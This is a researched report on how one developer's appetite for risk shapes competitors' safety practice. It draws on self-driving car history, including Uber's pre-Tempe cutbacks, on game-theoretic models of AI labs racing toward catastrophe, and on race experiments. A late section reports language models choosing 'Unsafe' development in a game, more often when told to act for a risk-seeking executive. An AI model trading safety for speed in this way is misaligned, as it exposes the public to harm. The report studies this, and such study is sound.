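# How one developer's higher risk tolerance affects safety practice among its competitors: self-driving cars and frontier AI labs

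## How can one developer's appetite for risk affect its competitors?

Companies that develop a hazardous new technology rarely all take the same precautions. Suppose two companies test self-driving cars on the same streets. The first keeps two trained people in each car, avoids driving in rain or darkness, and expands only after months without a serious error. The second keeps one person in each car, drives in all conditions, and expands on a schedule it has promised to investors. The first company may lose the market if it keeps its precautions, but loosening them may hurt someone. Even if it changes nothing, lawmakers and passengers may treat the two companies alike if the second company's car kills a pedestrian.

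Permits, crash reports and investigations form a long public record of this situation in the self-driving car industry. The same question arises for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would prefer. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

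### What counts as risk tolerance

A developer's risk tolerance is the chance of harm it accepts in exchange for speed, lower cost or market position. Its conduct is better evidence of this than its mission statement. For a self-driving car company, that conduct includes how many miles it drives before taking the human out of the car, what weather and speeds it permits, and whether it stops testing after a near miss. These choices are part of its safety practice, which is everything a developer does to prevent harm, including what it discloses. For Askell and colleagues, responsible development includes a willingness to abandon projects that fail a high safety bar and to delay a release until the developer has established that it is safe. Abandoning a project or delaying a release costs money, so a developer's willingness to do either is evidence of how much risk it tolerates.

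A crash by itself is weak evidence of a developer's appetite for risk, because careful companies also make mistakes. In October 2021 a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the crash to tiny rounding errors that made the driving software shut down. Nothing in that account suggests that managers had weighed the danger and accepted it. Other accidents do show such a choice. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study of the US chemical industry, gives the example of an accident that reveals a decision to underinvest in safety systems.

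Companies may also take different precautions because they disagree about the danger. A company that believes its cars are nearly ready will remove its safety staff early without thinking it is taking a large risk. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident developer may fall below an acceptable standard unintentionally. Whether a company misjudges the risk or knowingly accepts it hardly matters to a competitor, which sees only a rival moving faster. The difference is important when choosing a remedy, because better information may correct a mistaken belief but will do little about a company that knowingly accepts the risk.

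Misleading regulators about an accident is different from taking large risks, and a company can do either without the other. When California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, officials objected both to a crash and to what the company had told them about it, so the suspension is an imperfect measure of how regulators punish risk-taking.

### Automated driving and who regulates it

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the car may steer, brake or accelerate, but a human must supervise it throughout. This is driver assistance, which SAE International calls "driver support". From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (hardware and software together) does the whole driving task under set conditions. A person must still be ready to take over on request at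 Level 3, but not at Level 4. A robotaxi uses an automated driving system to carry passengers for hire.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters commercially because California's permits for autonomous vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) describes a loophole through which companies market advanced driver assistance as if it were self-driving and avoid the scrutiny that comes with a permit.

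Developers of automated driving systems normally begin testing with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who must take over when the system errs. They later test without one, and finally open a driverless service to the public. A developer's risk tolerance is easiest to observe when it removes the safety driver, because no one in the car can then correct a mistake. California began requiring companies to take these steps in order in 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

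No single American agency decides when a self-driving car is safe enough. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards, collects crash reports and can compel recalls, but does not license automated driving systems before they reach the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce.

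States grant self-driving car companies permission to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers must then apply to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling. The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of injury, which the regulations don't define, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

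Other states have their own rules; ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers a recent Texas law. Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that states compete for companies by keeping their rules permissive, so the weakest rules become the national minimum. If so, a risk-tolerant developer can move to a lenient state, and a careful one must decide whether to follow. A bill before Congress in March 2026 would have overridden all state and local rules.

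### Five routes from one company to the others

Downward pressure occurs when a rival's looser safety practice leads a more careful developer to loosen its own. It can happen without an accident. In Askell and colleagues' account, one company cuts its investment in safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others now have a reason to make the same cut. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

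The argument depends on there being an advantage to coming first, and the paper acknowledges that there may not be one. Late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and wait until the regulations are clear. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for them.

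After a failure, officials can penalise the company responsible or change the rules for every company. A firm-specific sanction, such as a suspended permit, does not restrict competitors and may send them customers. Regulatory spillover occurs when restrictions fall on companies that had no part in the failure. The clearest case is a common rule that binds every developer. Barnett and King say officials sanction whole industries because one policy is easier to administer than many, and because regulators often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. The US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

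If that is right, better information and more targeted regulatory powers should reduce the spillover. Under its 2018 rules, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Since April 2026, it can also limit a single company's fleet size, operating area, speed or the weather in which its cars can operate. On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, from driverless operation on California freeways after several of its cars entered an active construction closure (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Waymo kept its service on surface streets.

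Reputational spillover is the loss of trust, customers or investment that one company's failure causes other companies. Barnett and King measured it in share prices, using accidents at US chemical plants before and after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the industry by about 0.3%. After Bhopal had made the whole industry suspect, a similar accident lowered them by about 1.1%, which was still a small drop. The effect became negligible once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a programme of self-regulation.

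*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* likens an industry's reputation to a "weak link" good, whose quality depends on the worst contributor. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, describes something similar in San Francisco, where residents soured on self-driving cars in general as incidents accumulated.

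A developer can also learn from a competitor's failures without suffering them itself. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, a study of fatal US coal-mining accidents from 1983 to 2006, found that mining companies learned how to prevent disasters both from their own experience and from other companies'. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, found that US freight railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, largely through outside investigators' recommendations and regulators' interventions.

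Robotaxi companies have less of that machinery, and Bauranov finds that they repeat one another's errors. Eight months after a Cruise car drove on with a pedestrian pinned beneath it, a Waymo car hooked a metal barrier, kept moving and scraped five parked vehicles. Companies can also forget what they have learned. UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler in which a serious accident pushed firms towards safety, and away from efficiency and innovation, until they began to forget its lessons.

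The remaining route is differentiation, in which a careful company uses its caution to attract customers. Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers, and by June 2026 it reported a rate of injury-causing crashes 82% below the human rate over more than 270 million driverless miles. Its chief executive has also spoken in favour of government regulation, while Tesla resists standardised reporting and outside oversight. Differentiation works only if customers can recognise caution, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. A good record also doesn't protect a company from its own lapses. Nusca cites Waymo's figures alongside the DMV's finding that the company's cars were an "imminent hazard" on freeways.

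| Route | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Downward pressure | A careful developer drops a safeguard or brings a launch forward after a rival gains ground without that safeguard |
| Regulatory spillover | New rules, permit delays or restrictions reach companies that had no failure of their own |
| Reputational spillover | Passengers, partners or investors leave competitors after another company's crash, though officials have imposed nothing on them |
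| Learning | Competitors test for the same fault or change a procedure, often after an investigator's report |
| Differentiation | A careful developer keeps its safeguards, publishes its results and wins customers or permits because of them |

Several of these can happen at once. *No pain, yet gain?* (Min, 2019), a study of fatal events in the airline industry, treats learning and damage as two effects of the same crisis, so a competitor's crash may leave an airline both safer and poorer. A company can also advertise its caution to set itself apart while competitive pressure leads it to shorten its tests. The effects may also differ from one safeguard to another within the same company.

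### Why cause is hard to show

There are too few companies to run a meaningful regression. Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, by Bauranov's count in Issues in Science and Technology, and he expects the number of operators to stay in single digits.

Deaths are too rare to show whether one developer's appetite for risk affects a rival's safety. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and had been in crashes that killed two people, and critics pointed out that this was worse than the average for human drivers. By February 2026 the cars had driven 200 million miles with no further deaths, and Bauranov called the record somewhat better than the human one. Two deaths in 200 million miles are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles, against a national average of 1.1. The California Senate Transportation Committee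 had already warned that the numbers were too small to draw a conclusion. When a company's own level of safety is this uncertain, fatality figures cannot show a change caused by a rival, so the evidence has to come from what companies do.

Technology and politics also change at the same time. NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025 and adopted a framework that favours removing regulatory barriers, while Tesla was trying to enter the robotaxi business. If Waymo had relaxed a precaution that year, it might have been responding to Tesla or to a more lenient regulator, or better software might have made the precaution unnecessary. Cummings expects companies to cut corners wherever regulation and standards are weak, and that could happen even if they were all responding to the same market rather than to each other.

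Barnett and King warn of a related error, which sociologists call "bad functionalism." It means explaining an institution by the problem it might solve, without checking what conditions were like before the institution existed. This mistake is easy to make when a new safety rule follows a famous crash.

Timing is the easiest check on a causal claim, though it is better at ruling out causes than at establishing them. California's first rules for driverless testing took effect on 2 April 2018, about two weeks after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but state officials had written the rules before the crash. The relevant date is when a decision was made, which may be long before it was announced.

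Companies and officials also give reasons for what they do, and those reasons deserve the most weight when they are awkward for the speaker. A developer may use a competitor as an excuse for a change it wanted anyway, and a regulator may cite a notorious accident to win support for a rule that staff drafted years earlier.

Internal documents such as emails, board papers and test logs give more direct evidence of how a company made a decision. But most become public through lawsuits and accident investigations, so the public record covers companies whose cars crashed much better than it covers the competitors whose reactions are in question.

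The most demanding test is to look at companies that the risk-tolerant rival does not threaten, such as a robotaxi operator in a country where the rival has no service. If these companies also relaxed the same safeguard in the same months, competition with that rival probably was not the cause. Barnett and King made a similar comparison and found that share returns were about 0.9 percentage points lower for firms in the same industry as an accident than for firms in other industries. Few comparisons are as clean for self-driving cars. Even a developer of driverless trucks, which does not compete for robotaxi passengers, may depend on the same investors and federal regulator as a robotaxi company and so be affected by its choices.

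## What do models and experiments predict when one competitor takes more risk?

The public record shows what a careful company did alongside a risk-tolerant rival, but not what it would have done without one. A formal model allows that comparison because its author can change one company and hold everything else fixed. The results depend on the author's assumptions, above all about how much the winner gains and who is harmed in a disaster. In experiments, paid volunteers make real choices, so their behaviour doesn't have to be assumed, but the stakes are only a few pounds.

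### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

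A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity roughly corresponds to the winner's share of the market.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.2. The follower then compares two options:

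- If it overtakes, its own system succeeds with a probability just under *s* − 0.2, so overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2.
- If it stays behind, the leader's system succeeds with probability *s*. The follower values that success at 0.5, so staying behind is worth 0.5*s*.

Staying behind is at least as good as long as *s* is no more than 0.4. The general rule, which matches the expression in the paper, is:

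leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could overtake at 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 from staying behind. The leader therefore accepts a 60% chance of disaster, although it is ahead and would prefer to be careful. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could take complete precautions and still win.

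This is the safest of several equilibria, or pairs of choices that neither team wants to change alone. If the follower kept cutting its own precautions to stay just behind, the leader's safety could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, because the leader would lose the race by becoming more careful. At 0.2, the follower has no precautions left to cut.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

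### A follower that minds disaster less

In the paper, every team regards a disaster as equally bad and values it at 0. The following extension, which is not in the paper, changes that value to *d* only for the follower. A company with few assets might be in the follower's position. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if its ability to pay caps its losses.

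Each of the follower's options now includes the value it places on a disaster:

- Overtaking is worth (*s* − gap) + (1 − *s* + gap) × *d*.
- Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − enmity) + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

Setting staying behind at least equal to overtaking and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the highest safety level at which the leader still wins:

leader's safety = gap × (1 − *d*) ÷ enmity

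With the same gap and enmity as before and a *d* of 0.25, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The follower gets 0.325 from either option, so it stays behind. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%, even though the same team wins and the leader's own view of disaster has not changed. The risk-tolerant team puts downward pressure on the leader's safety without winning the race, because the leader has to keep its safety low enough that the other team has no reason to overtake it.

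The formula applies only until *d* reaches 1 minus enmity, which is 0.5 in this example, and the effect stops growing there. At that point the leader's safety equals the gap, 0.2, and the follower would have to abandon all precautions just to catch up. An even more reckless follower has no more precautions to abandon, so a large head start keeps the leader's safety from falling far, even against the most reckless rival.

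The leader also has to judge its rival correctly. Suppose it keeps its safety level at 0.4 because it thinks the follower fears disaster as much as the leader does, when the follower's *d* is 0.25. Overtaking is then worth about 0.4 to the follower, and staying behind only 0.35. The follower wins with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster is about 80%, which is worse than if the leader had cut its precautions. If the leader instead wrongly thinks its rival is reckless, it reduces safety unnecessarily.

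These results rely on a contest in which the slightest lead wins everything and the loser's product harms no one. With robotaxis, however, a company that arrives second in a city can still carry passengers there, and its cars can still hit people.

### When competition does not erode safety

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capability varying over twice the range of safety, the paper's formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions sharply, because a small cut can decide the race.

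Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the effect of openness about capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. They modeled states developing dangerous military technology, where a small lead improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. States that learn they are close compete harder, while states that learn they are far apart relax. In a very decisive race, the first effect is stronger and openness is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances less, and publishing everyone's capabilities is often safer than leaving each state to guess about the others.

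A laggard may also have good reasons to wait rather than take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models competition between states. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to keep up safety work while competing on everything else. The companies trust one another, and all of them gain substantially if everyone is careful. A careful company loses little if others neglect safety, and a company that neglects safety gains little by it. All of them lose heavily if everyone neglects safety. Two of these conditions have counterparts in the two-team race. Low enmity means that the follower gains little by overtaking, and a low *d* means that a disaster would hurt it too.

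Askell and colleagues also question whether AI development has a finish line. If companies are trying to stay ahead indefinitely, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, just as in the two-team race. Sudden jumps in capability would increase the temptation to cut corners, because a company could gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could punish it for carelessness.

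Their analysis assumes, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. Employees and managers also care whether their products hurt people. A careful company may therefore resist pressure to lower its safety standards for longer than these models imply, and a risk-tolerant one may tolerate less risk than its market position suggests.

### When a disaster ruins every company

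A careful company has more reason to hold back if its own recklessness could destroy the whole industry. In September 2026, the head of the AI lab Anthropic called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Later that month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government intervention.

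Each firm in the model can change its development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's capability can at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm crossed the threshold.

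A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate *β*. The threshold rises at a speed *g*, where full-speed development is 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is in the model. Two cut-offs divide the possible outcomes:

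| Effective hazard | Outcome when the firms start level at the safety threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cut-off is the extra profit growth a firm gets by switching from pacing to racing, whatever its rival does. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

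In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, but each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead. The leader slows to the threshold's speed until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it makes slowing down irrational for a firm that expects no response.

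Two firms can nevertheless keep pacing without a contract or regulator. Suppose that both pace, and each will race forever if the other ever speeds up. A firm that speeds up first gains a temporary lead but gives up a safe future for a dangerous one. When the hazard lies in the middle region, each firm will hold back as long as permanent pacing is worth more to it than permanent racing. But the firm in front can lose a lot by pacing, because it has to let the follower catch up before they settle at the same speed. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing and stay ahead.

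This arrangement depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. AI labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn about a rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm can then develop at full speed throughout the delay before its rival responds. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and the delay is a year, that firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as those from the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

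Knowledge about rivals therefore makes pacing easier here, although it made the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model more dangerous. The teams in that model chose their precautions once and could not respond to each other. Firms that meet every day can use what they know to detect a breach and respond to it.

The two firms in the main model have the same profits, value the future equally and face the same risk, so neither is more risk-tolerant than the other. One of the paper's results allows their profits to differ, and in that case pacing lasts only if each firm prefers it to a race. By the same reasoning, one firm that cared much less about disaster could make pacing impossible for both. Impatience also favours racing in the model, which suggests that a company under pressure for quick returns would be a poor partner in pacing.

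### One careful lab or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, using illustrative numbers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

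In Gan's baseline, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would nearly halt capability research, cutting its share of computing power to 0.06%. The labs would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

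The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates but keeps all the benefit of a better chance at the prize. Gan measures this by how much safety a lab must gain to accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much, and 0.075 of that comes from competition for the prize.

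Gan then let one lab slow down while the other two chose their best responses:

| Share of computing power the careful lab puts into capability research | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows down | Chance of catastrophe if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

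Even a near-total halt by one lab achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring, because its rivals still run two of the three projects that could cause a catastrophe. The rivals slow down a little rather than speeding up to take advantage of the halt. If they hadn't changed their behaviour, the same formulas would put the risk at about 61%, so their slowing down lowers it by only about four percentage points.

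In the model, whether rivals imitate a lab that slightly changes its speed depends on the size of the winner's prize. With three labs, rivals move in the same direction if the prize is more than three times the stake that each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and in the opposite direction if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times the stake, where a small change produces no response. A lab that became slightly more reckless would therefore make its rivals less careful only if the prize were above that threshold. Otherwise, its own speed would still add to everyone's danger.

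All these figures depend heavily on inputs that Gan assumed. The 75% risk and the 18-month period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced it, so the model is not evidence that competition is that strong. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes labs choose the 50% share.

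Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. This calibration works only at higher levels of risk, but the model's figure should be higher than the surveys' because the model assumes a full-speed race. The finding that a common rule does more than one lab's restraint is more reliable than any particular percentage, because the other labs' projects continue when one lab holds back.

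Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could still make the race safer by increasing safety work, but the labs would offset part of that gain by going faster. If every lab raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall to 54%. With the same increase in safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan did not estimate how well the accord's audits and oversight would work in practice.

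In the model, the labs would also slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, and rivals abroad could use the findings too.

### People and language models in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

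In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid more whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

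At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum probability, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had always chosen Unsafe therefore had a 90% chance of losing everything.

The results did not support either of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but participants chose it in about 56% of decisions in both groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but participants' choices in an earlier gambling task did not predict this. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions.

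The design may explain part of the first result. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90%, so playing Unsafe once carried little risk in every group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players' choices were related to their rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607). That figure applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing downward pressure, in which a careful player takes more risk after seeing a rival do so.

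The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers had not predicted it. Their preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave a coefficient of only 0.28, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.057). The two players in a pair also influence each other's choices from the first round, so the researchers warn against reading the result as the causal effect of one move on the next.

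The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. In the fullest analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the relationship was reversed.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Both of the original researchers took part in this follow-up. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and the human players chose it 56% of the time.

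The models also reacted to rivals in different ways. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. It barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on whether the model was ahead or behind. Models with similar averages could therefore respond very differently to a reckless opponent.

These choices may not reflect much understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of play only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models whose choices they compared with people's. Telling a model to act for a more risk-seeking executive also raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are better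 evidence of how a company might instruct an AI agent than of how the company itself would behave.

A more basic limitation of the human experiment as a guide to companies is that a setback cost the winner their earnings but hurt nobody else. There were no pedestrians who could be injured, no regulators who could restrict both players after one failed, and no customers who could abandon them both. The players also could not negotiate or sign an agreement, and each had two minutes to make a decision that at a company would involve engineers, lawyers and a board.

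Every participant also faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can show how people's choices varied with what a rival had just done, but not how much risk they would have taken without a rival.

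## What did Uber do differently before the Tempe crash, and how did others respond?

In a two-team race, the company that is behind can catch up only by giving up precautions. Uber was well behind when it set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015, six years after Google started the project later renamed Waymo. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, expected robotaxis to undercut any business that paid human drivers. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), he thought Uber would cease to matter unless it at least tied for first place. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

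### From San Francisco to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. About 20 other companies, including Google, already had one. Uber argued that the rules did not apply because a person had to supervise its cars at all times. The state disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. During the short pilot, the cars also ran red lights. Uber blamed a safety driver, but *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that the driving software was at fault.

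Within hours of the revocation, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, used Twitter to invite Uber to his state, and the cars left for Arizona by truck the next day. Ducey had signed an order in 2015 that let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. The episode fits Bauranov's argument that states compete for developers by keeping their rules permissive.

Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were also testing near Phoenix, so testing in a lenient state does not by itself show a high tolerance for risk. But both companies had also accepted California's permit, which required them to report crashes and how often a person had to take over. Uber got a California permit in 2017, after the dispute, but Arizona became its largest test site.

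### More miles and fewer people

Uber's cars needed far more human help than Waymo's. In one week of March 2017, they averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a straight road through Scottsdale, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles in California in 2017, 12 News reported. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but those differences hardly explain a 400-fold gap.

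The industry also judged progress by miles driven. Wired reports that Uber's managers told staff to "crush miles" and that by late 2017 the company boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week.

Uber at first put two people in each car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that this was the reason. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers, told Wired that a driver would normally work alone only with more mature software.

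The industry was already familiar with the danger of relying on one person. People who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Google saw this in 2013, when employees trying out its cars on their commute typed on their phones and even slept while the cars drove on the highway. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no supervision.

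In November 2017, Waymo announced that some of its cars near Phoenix were running with nobody in the driver's seat. Those cars seldom needed human help, while Uber's still needed it every few miles, so having fewer people in the car did not make Waymo more reckless than Uber.

Because Uber put only one person in each car, it relied heavily on its ban on using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban, fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found that managers rarely looked at video from the driver-facing cameras, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Two of the drivers Uber fired told Wired that they would not have used their phones with a colleague beside them.

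### Restrictions on braking

The test cars were Volvo XC90s, which come with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Both problems were real, but the two companies solved them within nine months of the crash.

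Uber also restricted its own software's ability to brake in an emergency. According to Business Insider, its engineers did this in November 2017 because they feared false alarms would make the car brake hard and startle other drivers. Two days earlier, a product document had set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. One employee pointed out that gentler braking would also make the ride smoother.

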